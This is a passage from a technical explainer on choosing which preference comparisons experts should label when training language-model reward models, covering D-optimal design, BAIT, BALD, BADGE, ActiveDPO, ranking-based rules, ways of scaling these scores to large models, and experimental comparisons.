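Suppose the target consists of two comparisons, one between outputs that differ by one point in factual support and one between outputs that differ by one point in formatting.

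| Candidate | Gain on factual support | Gain on formatting | BAIT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0022 | 0.00001 | 0.0022 |
| B | 0.0814 | 0 | 0.0814 |
| C | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

BAIT also picks B, but it ranks A above C. Labeling C would reduce the uncertainty about formatting by a larger proportion than labeling A would reduce any uncertainty, but the formatting margin is already known so precisely that the reduction hardly matters.

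Ash and colleagues show the difference more clearly with artificial data. Every data point lay along one of 100 directions, and the most common direction occurred 10,000 times as often as the rarest. The determinant rule cycled through all the directions equally, while BAIT concentrated on the common ones and had a much lower expected error. When the data came from a normal distribution with the same variances, the two rules performed almost identically.

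A similar effect appeared in experiments on handwritten digits. When the features were a random projection of the images, BAIT beat the other methods by a large margin, but a version of BAIT without F did no better than those methods. The differences were small when a network had learned the features. A reward model's features come from a trained language model, so they are probably closer to the learned features than to the random projection.

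Unlike the D-optimal gain, BAIT's objective isn't submodular, so picking one candidate at a time has no such guarantee. Ash and colleagues therefore pick twice as many candidates as they need, then repeatedly remove the least useful one until half remain. This sometimes gave better results than stopping at the required number, and picking more than twice as many didn't help.

### Information about parameters or predictions

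Kirsch and Gal showed that many of these scores approximate either the information that the new labels would give about the model's parameters or the information they would give about the labels of target comparisons.

Information about the parameters is the expected fall in their entropy. If the plausible weights roughly follow a normal distribution with variance H⁻¹, the expected information from a batch is

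½ log det(I + Σ p(1 − p)ggᵀH⁻¹),

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the batch. For one comparison, this is half the D-optimal gain, or 0.234 nats for B. Knowing the experts' answers in advance wouldn't improve this score, because they don't appear in it.

BALD, a method from 2011, estimates the same quantity from predictions. It samples many plausible versions of the model and subtracts the average entropy of their predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If B's margin follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 4, the average probability is about 0.715, which has an entropy of 0.60 nats. The average entropy of the separate predictions is about 0.40 nats, so the expected information gain from labeling B is about 0.20 nats. The matrix formula gives a similar value, but Kirsch and Gal warn that the normal approximation may be poor when there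 are few labels, which is when selection matters most.

BatchBALD extends BALD to batches and accounts for overlap between the labels, but this involves calculating over the possible combinations of answers. Ten comparisons have 1,024 combinations, and each further comparison doubles the number. The matrix formula doesn't require this calculation.

A cheaper version replaces the logarithm of the determinant with a trace. Since log(1 + x) is never greater than x, the information is at most

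½ Σ p(1 − p) · gᵀH⁻¹g.

For a single choice, this ranks candidates exactly as the D-optimal gain does. For a batch, it adds up scores that are each calculated with the same H, so it doesn't account for redundancy among the candidates. Ten copies of B score 2.98 nats in total, whereas the determinant formula gives 0.97.

Expected squared gradient length, p(1 − p)‖g‖², also leaves out H⁻¹, which amounts to assuming that past labels have determined the parameters equally well in every direction. This is why C scored eleven times as high as B. Kirsch and Gal show that squared gradient length is approximately an upper bound, up to a constant, on twice the information about the parameters.

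BADGE accounts for redundancy within a batch, but past labels affect its choices only through the current model. It treats the model's most likely label as correct, computes the loss gradient for that label, and favors batches whose gradients are long and point in different directions. In its original form, it chooses a batch with probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of inner products between the gradients. In practice, it uses a faster procedure that favors gradients far from those already picked.

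BADGE's gradient for a comparison has length (1 − p)‖g‖, where p is the probability of the more likely label. This length is 0.32 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.95 for C. If the developer wanted only one comparison, the original form would choose C about 80% of the time. It would never put two copies of B in the same batch, because the determinant of two parallel gradients is zero. The D-optimal rule would include both copies, because even the second adds twice as much as C.

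BADGE also understates the information in confident pairs because it always assumes the likelier label. The squared length of its gradient is (1 − p)²‖g‖², whereas the trace of the Fisher information is p(1 − p)‖g‖². For C, the squared length is less than a seventh of the trace. Kirsch and Gal suggest drawing the assumed label at random from the model's probabilities, which would remove the bias but add noise.

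BAIT belongs with the scores for information about predictions, alongside the prediction-oriented method of Bickford Smith and colleagues. If a candidate's label supplies some of the information about the parameters that a target label would give, the target label can add less. This reduction equals the information that the candidate's label gives about the target's label. BAIT minimises a trace approximation of the information about the parameters that the target labels could still add.

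For the held-out comparison that differs by one point of factual support, the determinant version of this calculation gives

½ log(1 + 0.218) − ½ log(1 + 0.218 / 1.597) = 0.035 nats

for B's label. The earlier calculation with two versions of the model, in the style of Mussmann and colleagues, gave 0.037 nats.

BAIT accounts for redundancy, unlike the trace for parameter information, although both use a trace. Candidates contribute to H_new, which BAIT inverts, so each choice changes the value of the next. Adding B to the batch lowers the BAIT gain of another copy of B on factual support from 0.081 to 0.037.

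| Score | Information about | Uses H from past labels | Discounts near copies in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | Parameters | No | No |
| Trace of p(1 − p)ggᵀH⁻¹ | Parameters | Yes | No |
| D-optimal gain | Parameters | Yes | Yes |
| BADGE | Parameters | No | Yes |
| BAIT | Predictions | Yes | Yes |

Ash and colleagues also tried a determinant in BAIT's objective, but the target then has no effect on which batch is chosen. The logarithm of det(F · H_new⁻¹) is log det(F) − log det(H_new), and the first term is the same for every batch. The experiment therefore compared information about predictions with information about parameters, as Kirsch and Gal point out, and didn't settle whether a trace or a determinant works better. To keep the target in the determinant version, one has to add the identity matrix before taking the determinant.

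### From robot movements to language models

Researchers used these ideas to learn rewards for robots before applying them to language models. Biyik and colleagues showed people two robot movements and asked which they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and the answers followed the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between the two movements' features corresponds to g.

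Volume removal, an earlier rule, selects the question whose answer should rule out the most possible weight vectors. A weight vector counts as partly ruled out if it gave the actual answer a low probability. A comparison of two identical movements is ideal under this rule, because every weight vector gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer then removes half of the volume of possible weight vectors, even though it provides no information about which weights are right. In the running example, volume removal would pick A for much the same reason. Biyik and colleagues had found failures of this rule in earlier work and switched to choosing questions by their expected information about the weights, which is zero for identical movements.

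To build a batch, they shortlisted the most informative questions and looked for a set with a large determinant. For two questions with information scores u₁ and u₂, the determinant is

u₁²u₂²(1 − s²),

where s is their similarity, from near 0 for very different questions to 1 for identical ones. Two identical questions score zero, however informative they are separately. This batch method learned people's preferences better than the simpler ways of spreading out the questions that they tried.

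However, their similarity measure is the ordinary distance between feature differences, which, unlike H, gives the same weight to settled and unsettled directions. It also treats a comparison and its mirror image, with the two movements swapped, as very different, because swapping them changes g to −g. The matrix ggᵀ is the same in both cases, so the D-optimal gain treats the mirror image as a repeat.

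Shen and colleagues brought D-optimal design to reward models for language models by applying it to the features before the last layer. Their basic score for a batch is

det(Σ p(1 − p)ggᵀ),

with the sum over the batch alone. A past-aware version adds the contributions of earlier labels before taking the determinant. They preferred the determinant to BAIT-style criteria partly because it doesn't require choosing target comparisons. Both versions did better than the other rules in their experiments.

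In a small two-dimensional demonstration, the D-optimal rule often compared many points with a single anchor point. It balanced variety with uncertain outcomes, whereas uncertainty sampling mainly compared points with similar rewards.

For large pools, Shen and colleagues don't pick candidates one at a time and update the matrix. They start with the whole pool, approximate how much the determinant would fall if they removed each candidate, and keep the candidates with the largest effects. Differentiating the determinant shows that this ranks candidates by

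p(1 − p) · gᵀM⁻¹g,

where M is the information in the whole pool, plus the past labels in the past-aware version. The shortcut ranks candidates separately again, so near copies get near-identical scores. It does offer some protection, because a large group of copies raises M in its own direction and lowers the score of every member.

With ten copies each of A, B and C in the pool, the past-aware shortcut scores B at 0.084, C at 0.062 and A at 0.002. It would choose ten copies of B, while updating H produces seven of B and three of C. The basic version uses earlier labels only through p, so its scores don't reflect that those labels have already settled formatting. It scores B and C almost equally, at 0.098 and 0.099.

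Lin and colleagues use a related score in ActiveDPO, which selects comparisons for direct preference optimisation. They pick the pair with the largest value of

√(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V = Σ ggᵀ + regularisation.

Here g is the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' implicit rewards, and the sum runs over the pairs already selected. The method updates V after each choice within a batch, so it discounts near copies of pairs already chosen. However, both the score and V omit p(1 − p).

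This omission matters for pairs with confident predictions. Suppose the first output in a new candidate pair scores six points higher on support, so that g = (0, 6). The margin is 4.5, and the model predicts the result with 99% confidence. The pair's D-optimal gain is 0.330, below B's 0.468, but its ActiveDPO score is three times B's if V has the same proportions as H. Labeling the pair would then add as much to V as 36 even comparisons between outputs one point apart, although the label's Fisher information equals that of only about 1.6.

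The theory behind ActiveDPO gives some reason to leave out the factor p(1 − p). Lin and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated reward difference is at most a constant times their score, plus a small extra term. They assume true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so true margins can't exceed 2 and p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. Omitting the factor therefore changes little within that range, but the six-point pair falls outside it. In practice, they also scale gradients to length one, which limits how much such a pair can dominate.

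Lin and colleagues' proof covers very wide, fully connected networks. They acknowledge that one step of the argument has no general proof for transformers, the architecture language models use.

### Labels that settle a ranking

If the aim is to rank every pair correctly, refining the estimate of a margin whose sign is already clear wastes labels. Zhao and Jun design their method to avoid this.

Their simpler rule picks the comparison with the largest value of

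width − |d|,

where the width is how far the true margin could plausibly be from its estimate d. This is how much the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. The width is proportional to √(gᵀH⁻¹g), so the rule combines the variance from experimental design with uncertainty sampling's preference for small margins.

The choice of confidence level can change the order of the candidates. In the example, a width of one standard deviation gives scores of 0.22 for A, 0.50 for B and −0.74 for C, so the rule picks B and treats C's ranking as settled. With two standard deviations, the scores are 0.44, 2.50 and 0.53. The rule still picks B, but C moves ahead of A.

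Zhao and Jun prove how much this can help in a simple case with n unrelated directions, where one margin is a small number ε and the rest are 1. A rule that always picks the widest interval labels every direction about equally until it has settled the hardest one, so it needs on the order of n/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy directions and needs on the order of n + 1/ε². With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The D-optimal rule would also cycle through the directions here, because with t past labels in a direction and no regularisation, the gain from another label is log(1 + 1/t), whatever the margin.

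The more general guarantee belongs to a different algorithm, which plans what share of the labels to give each comparison. The ideal plan minimises

max (gᵀH⁻¹g / d²),

where the maximum runs over all comparisons, d is the true margin, and H is the average information per label under the plan. Zhao and Jun call the smallest achievable value ρ*. It is large when some pairs are close to ties and hard to learn about from the others. The algorithm doesn't know the true margins, so it estimates them in rounds, gradually dropping the pairs whose rankings it has settled.

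The algorithm ranks every pair in the pool correctly with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The number of labels it needs has a leading term proportional to ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates reliable. Zhao and Jun describe this as the first guarantee for the problem that adapts to the difficulty of the actual pairs. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

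They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. For the logistic model, the ρ* term is within a factor of 1/(8κ) of that limit, apart from constants and logarithms, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest true margin. This factor is about 1.2 when the largest margin is 2 and about 19 when it is 5. The comparison leaves out the other terms, so it doesn't show that the algorithm's total number of labels is close to the minimum.

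The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The features are fixed, and some set of weights gives the true preference probabilities exactly.
- No pair is an exact tie.
- The developer knows a lower limit on p(1 − p) for the warm-up.
- Experts can judge the same comparison repeatedly and give independent answers each time.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy with a single expert, who may remember the earlier answer. The algorithm even requires fresh labels on all the comparisons from its main rounds before it fits the final model. The proof can't reuse the original labels because the confidence bound doesn't hold for labels that the algorithm chose to collect in response to earlier answers.

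In a test with artificial data, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that reuses the labels. The pool had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all depended on the same extra direction. The algorithm settled more of the rankings than five other rules, as judged by estimated confidence widths. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept choosing hard pairs, so its labels gave little information about the other directions. The results are for about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, or at least 100 per pair, far more than an expert project could collect.

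Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on a public dataset of human preferences, using fixed features from a small language model and batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, it ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the same five rules. D-optimal design did well early on and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with their rule. They attribute the D-optimal slowdown to the method ignoring the labels, but the formula they give for it uses the labels through p(1 − p). More likely, this factor changes too little with the margin to direct labeling toward the pairs whose ranking is still in doubt.

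## What makes these scores affordable for large models?

With two features, every score so far takes a few lines of arithmetic. A reward model built on a language model may have 7 billion parameters, and the gradient g then has as many entries. At two bytes per entry, one gradient takes 14 GB. In the ActiveDPO experiments, Lin and colleagues chose from 3,000 candidate pairs per round, and storing the full gradients for all of them would take 42 TB. They compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which at four bytes each reduces the total to about 98 MB.

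The information matrix H is a bigger problem because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The table assumes four bytes per entry of H, and its second and third rows use gradient sizes from Min and colleagues.

| Numbers kept per gradient | One gradient | 3,000 gradients | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (all parameters) | 14 GB | 42 TB | 196 million TB |
| 42 million (adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model) | 160 MB | 480 GB | 7,100 TB |
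| 65,536 (the same adapters, compressed) | 256 KB | 0.8 GB | 17 GB |
| 8,192 (random projection) | 33 KB | 98 MB | 268 MB |
| 4,000 (last-layer features) | 16 KB | 48 MB | 64 MB |

Time is also a constraint, because selection needs each gradient in a batch separately, while ordinary training needs only their sum. *LoRIF* (2026), which compresses gradients to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, treats storing or recomputing individual gradients as a separate bottleneck from the curvature.

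Comparisons save some computation without losing accuracy. Since g is the difference between two outputs' gradients, ten outputs to one prompt need only ten gradients to cover all 45 pairs. The same g also works for both possible labels. Both savings still apply under any compression that multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix.

### Scoring only the last layer

Counting only the final layer's weights as parameters takes the least compute. The model already computes the features for g when it scores an output, so the developer doesn't need to backpropagate through the network. With 4,000 features, the developer can invert H exactly and use the D-optimal and BAIT formulas unchanged.

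Shen and colleagues used a small reward model with three hidden layers. Its inputs were fixed language-model embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing each prompt and output. Retraining the reward model on 10,000 labels took a few minutes on a GPU server. They consider the selection step fast enough to run while a user waits.

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) found that the gradient structure that matters for influence is concentrated in a language model's output layer, and its method compresses only that layer. The finding may not apply to reward models, whose last layer produces a single score instead of next-token predictions.

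The main risk is that the features don't capture the property experts are judging. Suppose two medical answers match in formatting and factual support, but one recommends ten times the correct dose, which neither feature measures. Then g = (0, 0), and expected gradient length, the D-optimal gain and BAIT all give the pair a score of zero. The earlier layers could learn to represent the dose, so their gradients might be far from zero.

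A score of zero is correct if the developer retrains only the last layer after labelling, because the label is then useless and the reward model will never learn to judge doses. Shen and colleagues retrained the hidden layers as well, so their model could still learn something from such a label, but the rule wouldn't select that output for labelling. They acknowledge that the method depends on informative features, and conjecture that it worked because the embeddings were already close to linear features for the reward.

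The variances describe only the weights on existing features, so a drop in them can't reveal this problem. A random sample of expert labels is a better check. If the reward model keeps making confident mistakes on that sample while the D-optimal gains approach zero, the features are probably missing something that affects the labels.

### Adapter gradients

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rank-16 adapters have 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used adapters with about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.12% of their model. Lin and colleagues put the usual share at 1% to 2%, so each gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model would still have 70 to 140 million entries.

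If the developer trains only the reward model's adapters, this shortcut leaves nothing out, because a label can't change any other parameters. If the developer trains the whole model, the score covers only a small part of the change a label would cause. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained all the parameters, so they had to use full gradients.

The scores in the first round depend partly on random starting values. Usually one of the two thin matrices starts at zero and the other starts with random values. The gradient for the random matrix is then zero, and the gradient for the matrix that starts at zero is the full gradient multiplied by those random values.

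Adapters also save less time than space. To compute their gradients, the error signal still has to travel back through all the frozen layers.

### Random projection

Lin and colleagues shrink each gradient further by multiplying it by a random matrix with 8,192 rows. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection roughly preserves the lengths of a set of vectors and the inner products between them. The number of rows needed depends on the number of vectors and the tolerable error, but not on how many entries each vector originally had.

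With 8,192 rows, the typical error in a squared length is about 1.6%, which is small enough for expected gradient length. The typical error in the inner product of two unrelated gradients is about 1.1% of the product of their lengths. This error is harmless if the gradients point in similar directions, but it can reorder candidates whose inner products with the target are all close to zero. Influence scores are therefore more sensitive to these errors than gradient lengths are.

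ActiveDPO's score contains an inverse, so the lemma doesn't apply to it directly. The squared score can be rewritten, however, as

gᵀV⁻¹g = (1/λ) · min over w of [‖g − Gw‖² + λ‖w‖²],

where the columns of G are the gradients of the pairs already selected and λ is the regularisation. It measures how badly the selected gradients, mixed in the best proportions w, reproduce the candidate's gradient. A random projection preserves this well while the number of labels is far below 8,192. As the number approaches 8,192, the selected gradients can reproduce almost any projected gradient, and all the scores fall, even if the original space still has many unexplored directions.

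Lin and colleagues tested several projection sizes. Smaller sizes made the trained language model worse, while sizes above 8,192 didn't improve it further. They measured the quality of the final model with 50 labels per round, so their results support using 8,192 for similar labeling budgets but don't show how well the projection preserved the ranking of candidates.

Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether projection preserves the ranking, and their results were less reassuring. They computed gradients for 50 mathematics prompts on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and identified the 10% of gradients nearest to each one, before and after projection. Projecting the full gradients kept only about 13% of these neighbours, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Discarding a random 90% of the entries before projecting kept nearly 80%. The pattern was the same on a 3-billion-parameter model.

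Discarding information shouldn't help, and the lemma doesn't explain why it would. Zhu and colleagues suspect rounding errors, since they calculated with 16-bit numbers and the projection adds up very many small terms. If they are right, higher-precision sums should help too. Their gradients came from reinforcement learning on mathematics, but a developer projecting full reward-model gradients could run the same check on 50 comparisons before trusting the scores.

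### Where the time goes

Lin and colleagues compare the computing resources that four selection rules need. In the table, n is the number of candidates, k the number of adapter parameters, d the projected size and B the batch size.

| Rule | Cost per round | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Constant | None |
| APO, which assumes the reward is linear in fixed features | nk + k²B | nk |
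| The rule of Muldrew and colleagues | n forward passes | n |
| ActiveDPO | nkd + nd² + d³ | nd |

For APO, k presumably stands for the number of features, since the rule doesn't use adapter gradients.

The largest term for ActiveDPO is nkd, the projection, but Lin and colleagues report that the forward and backward passes through the language model take most of the time in practice. They attribute this to fast matrix multiplication on GPUs, but the formulas also leave out the number of tokens. Suppose there are 3,000 outputs of 500 tokens each, 7 billion parameters and 100 million adapter parameters. Projection takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter per token, and sending the error signal back takes about the same number. Together they take about 2 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, eight times as many as the projection.

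Min and colleagues compressed each adapter gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying them by random numbers and adding them up in 65,536 equal bins, which takes less computation than a full projection. Computing and compressing the gradients of 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, or 0.4 seconds each, and computing influence from the compressed gradients took another 92 seconds. At 0.4 seconds each, 3,000 candidates would take 20 minutes. The uncompressed method took 28.8 hours because it computed the gradients twice instead of storing them, which would have required up to 16 TB.

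Generating outputs can take longer than scoring them, and ActiveDPO generates new ones in every round. When Zhu and colleagues timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model on batches of 128, generating answers took 320 seconds, while one forward and backward pass took 36 seconds. That pass produced a single gradient for the whole batch. Computing a separate gradient for each example would take longer and narrow the gap.

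*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reduces the computation in each pass by taking gradients from a smaller stand-in for the language model. It builds the stand-in by approximating the model's weight matrices with low-rank ones, penalising the approximation errors that would distort influence most.

### Approximating the inverse of H

If the developer keeps millions of parameters, H is too large to store, let alone invert, so methods at this scale approximate the inverse or its product with particular vectors.

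The usual first step is the Gauss-Newton approximation. The exact curvature of a deep network's loss includes a term that can make the curvature negative in some directions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) drops this term and adds a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix so that it can be inverted. For the logistic loss, the result is the sum of p(1 − p)ggᵀ plus regularisation. Fisher information scores use that matrix by definition, so this step isn't an approximation for them.

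**Kronecker factors.** K-FAC treats each layer separately. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal coming back to it. K-FAC approximates the layer's block of H by combining two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals, and inverts the block by inverting each one. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full block would take 1,100 TB, while the two small matrices take 134 MB. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that inputs and error signals vary independently. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting errors in scale. *Under the Influence* describes this family as the most faithful in theory of the three approximations it tests, and fitting it takes one pass over the training data.

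K-FAC is harder to use with comparisons. When B's two outputs have features (9, 3) and (9, 1), as in the earlier example, the shared 9 for formatting cancels in g. If the developer fits the factors to individual outputs, the 9s don't cancel, and B adds about 24 to the formatting entry of H. Features that most outputs share would then appear well measured even though no comparison had tested them.

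The conjugate gradient method finds H⁻¹v, the vector needed for influence scores, by improving an estimate repeatedly. Each step uses products of H with a vector, which a computer can calculate without storing H. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did this for their 1.2 million adapter parameters. When scoring influence on a fixed target, one solution works for every candidate. A D-optimal score needs H⁻¹g for each candidate, so 3,000 candidates would take 3,000 solutions. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also drew a new sample of 20 training examples at every step, although the method assumes that H stays the same. The added noise may partly explain why their influence scores were worse than plain gradient similarity at finding helpful comparisons.

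**DataInf.** Min and colleagues used a formula called DataInf:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ [I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)],

where H is now an average over the n training examples, each v is one example's loss gradient and λ is the damping. Each term comes from the exact inverse for a single example. DataInf averages these inverses, whereas the correct procedure is to average the curvatures and then invert. The formula needs only inner products between gradients, so it works well with compression.

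DataInf can be bad at separating settled directions from unsettled ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 past labels concern one direction, a single label concerns another, and the rest are unrelated to both. Each gradient has a squared length of 0.25, and λ is 0.001. The exact inverse is 21 times as large in the direction with one label as in the direction with 100. With DataInf, it is only 1.1 times as large, because examples unrelated to a direction dominate DataInf's average. Influence scores computed this way would be close to gradient similarity, and a D-optimal score would lose most of its benefit from H.

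Min and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case error grows with the square of each layer's size, but they note that the actual error could be much smaller.

**Compressing first.** Another group of methods compresses the gradients and then deals with the curvature in the smaller space. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) summarises several of them:

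- TRAK uses random projections of the whole gradient.
- LoGra projects a layer's inputs and error signals separately, so it never has to form the full gradient. If it shrinks both sides of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer to 64, the layer's gradient has 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million.
- GraSS drops most of the gradient's entries before projecting, much as Zhu and colleagues did.
- LoRIF stores each projected gradient as a product of thin matrices and keeps only the main directions of the curvature.

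The one-bit method stores only one bit for each projected number. A gradient of 8,192 numbers takes 1 KB, and 3,000 such gradients take 3 MB. One bit can record a number's sign but not its size, so a developer who wants expected gradient length has to store ‖g‖ separately.

Researchers designed these methods for examples with known labels, but a developer choosing comparisons can replace the loss gradient with g and multiply by p(1 − p) where the score requires it.

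### Inference in a subspace

Some scores, such as expected information gain, need many plausible versions of the reward model. Training five or ten separate networks is expensive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* instead varies the network along only 200 directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons, saving the parameters at regular intervals to get 200 snapshots.
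2. Find the 200 main directions along which the snapshots differ.
3. Describe every version of the network by 200 coordinates, which say how far to move from the last snapshot in each direction.
4. Start with a normal distribution over the coordinates and update it after each new label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity.
5. Draw 100 sets of coordinates and use the resulting networks to score the candidates.

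The matrix of uncertainties is only 200 by 200, and PreferenceEKF updates it with each label without retraining on earlier labels. On simulated robot tasks with 60 chosen labels, a PreferenceEKF run took 12.1 minutes, compared with 354.6 minutes for a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained parameters, and 780.2 minutes for a sampling method for the last layer. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

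Most of this advantage comes from updating the model quickly rather than from scoring. PreferenceEKF took 9.9 minutes when it chose comparisons at random, so active selection added only 2.2 minutes. The Laplace method took 354.1 minutes when it chose at random, almost as long as with active selection. Both competing methods, like the ensemble, retrained on all the labels at every step.

The filter assumes that label noise has a constant size, so the information it assigns to a comparison is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), rather than to p(1 − p) as in the logistic model. B would count for 36% as much as an even comparison with the same g, instead of 60%.

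A bigger concern is that the 200 directions can leave out features that didn't differ within the warm-up pairs. In a linear reward model, training moves the weights only along the gradient differences of the labelled comparisons, apart from the effect of regularisation. If the eight warm-up pairs differed only in formatting, the factual-support weight wouldn't move and the subspace would exclude it. B's gradient within the subspace would then be zero, so the method would never select B for labelling. A deep network's gradients change direction during training, which widens the subspace, but the subspace still reflects the first few labels.

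Random directions avoid this dependence. In a test on one task, the directions found from snapshots worked well when the subspace was small, but random ones matched or outperformed them as it grew. The snapshots also had to come from plain stochastic gradient descent, since those from Adam, the kind of optimiser most developers use for language models, gave poor results.

The reward models in the main experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work for reward models built on large language models. Storing 200 full snapshots of a model with 7 billion parameters would take 2.8 TB, and the matrix of directions would take another 2.8 TB. Storing 200 snapshots of the adapters in Min and colleagues' model would take 32 GB.

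### Which shortcut suits which score

The scores need different things from g and H, so a shortcut that works for one can ruin another.

| Score | What it needs | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradient length | ‖g‖ | Random projection | One-bit storage without a separate length |
| Influence on one target | H⁻¹v, computed once | Kronecker factors, conjugate gradients | A small projection when most inner products are near zero |
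| D-optimal gain | gᵀH⁻¹g for every candidate | Last-layer features, or projected gradients with an exact inverse | DataInf |
| BAIT | H and the target matrix F in the same coordinates | Last-layer features | A subspace that omits what the target outputs differ in |
| Information gain from sampled models | Many versions of the model | Subspace inference | A subspace built from unrepresentative labels |

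The look-ahead method based on the neural tangent kernel needs only inner products between gradients, so random projection suits it too.

### Fewer candidates and faster batches

The developer can also score only a random part of the pool. When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between outputs to different prompts, their 5,000 outputs could be paired in about 25 million ways, counting both orders of each pair. They scored a random 20,000 of these pairs. The best 250 of those are, on average, in the top 1.25% of the whole pool, while scoring every pair would have found the top 0.001%.

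Sampling candidates at random loses little if many comparisons in the pool are nearly as good as the best. Shen and colleagues found that the number of candidates had little effect on their results. But a random sample can miss rare cases. If a type of comparison makes up one in 100,000 of the pool, a random 20,000 will contain none of that type about 82% of the time. A developer who knows which rare cases matter can sample them separately.

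Choosing the batch adds another cost, since a careful rule rescores the remaining candidates after each choice. This is cheaper than it sounds. When a comparison with gradient difference x and c = p(1 − p) joins the batch, the variance of another candidate's margin falls by

c(gᵀH⁻¹x)² / (1 + c · xᵀH⁻¹x).

The developer computes H⁻¹x once and then needs only one inner product per candidate. With 4,000 features, choosing 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, including the updates to H⁻¹. This is close to the number needed to invert H initially, and a GPU can do it in seconds.

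The shortcut that Shen and colleagues use avoids even this. It is a first-order expansion of the determinant around the full pool, which is accurate for small changes, but keeping at most 1,000 of 20,000 candidates is a large change. With d features and no past labels, it predicts that removing the whole pool would reduce the determinant by d times its value, when the determinant would actually fall to zero. The approximation can therefore rank candidates but not realistically estimate how much a batch is worth. With last-layer features, it also saves too little time to justify giving up the protection against near copies.

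They mention a variant that draws candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. In the earlier pool of ten copies each of A, B and C, sampling by the past-aware scores would typically select five or six copies of B and about four of C. A batch of six B and four C has a total D-optimal gain of 2.04, compared with 2.05 from updating H after every choice and 1.94 from the plain ranking.

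Batch size affects how much computation the other steps take. ActiveDPO retrains the language model and recomputes the gradients once per 50 labels, including those of pairs it has already selected, so halving the batch size would double that work. With a small reward model on fixed embeddings, retraining takes only minutes, and Shen and colleagues found that their D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches.

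## How much better are these scores than cheaper rules in experiments?

Researchers test a selection rule by training one model on the labels it chose and another on the same number of random labels, then comparing the two on data that neither rule picked. Repeating this as labels accumulate produces a learning curve for each rule. The vertical gap between the curves is the improvement with the same number of labels, and the horizontal gap is the number of labels saved for the same performance. If error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of labels, a rule with 10% lower error than random choice needs 19% fewer labels to match it. To need a third fewer labels, a rule must have about 18% lower error.

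Fisher information scores on last-layer features have the best results so far for reward models of language outputs. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of expected gradient length, BADGE or influence scores.

### Information scores on last-layer features

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained small reward models on embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels and graded the results on 2,000 test prompts. They tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

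The eight rules were random choice, uncertainty sampling, the largest-margin rule, BatchBALD, the basic and past-aware versions of D-optimal selection, a rule that maximises det(Σ ggᵀ), and a coreset rule, which picks a small subset meant to train nearly the same model as the whole pool. Expected gradient length, BADGE and influence scores weren't among them.

Both D-optimal versions did best on agreement with the grader's ranking and on the quality of the output ranked first out of 500. The other rules' results varied more from run to run, which matters to a developer who has the budget to collect expert labels only once and can't average over five attempts.

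Shen and colleagues report these results only as learning curves and don't state how many labels any rule saves. The curves are enough to rank the rules, with D-optimal selection first, but not to claim, for example, that it needs half as many labels as another rule.

D-optimal selection beat both the det(Σ ggᵀ) rule, which leaves out p(1 − p), and uncertainty sampling, which leaves out g. In this setup, selecting for diversity or uncertainty alone worked less well than combining them.

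BatchBALD did worse than the past-aware version, although it estimates almost the same quantity, using sampled models. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method is more robust because it fits the earlier layers instead of treating them as uncertain too. How a developer estimates the information may matter as much as the decision to use it.

The experiment does not clearly show that adding past labels to the determinant helps, since Shen and colleagues describe the two D-optimal versions as leading together. One possible reason is that they drew 500 new prompts at random for every round. A fresh pool is less likely to repeat what earlier labels have settled than a fixed pool that the rule has been selecting from for months.

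In Zhao and Jun's test on human labels, D-optimal design did well only in the early stage, but an expert project with a few hundred labels may never get past that stage. Zhao and Jun's own rule also made the reward model better at choosing the best of several outputs.

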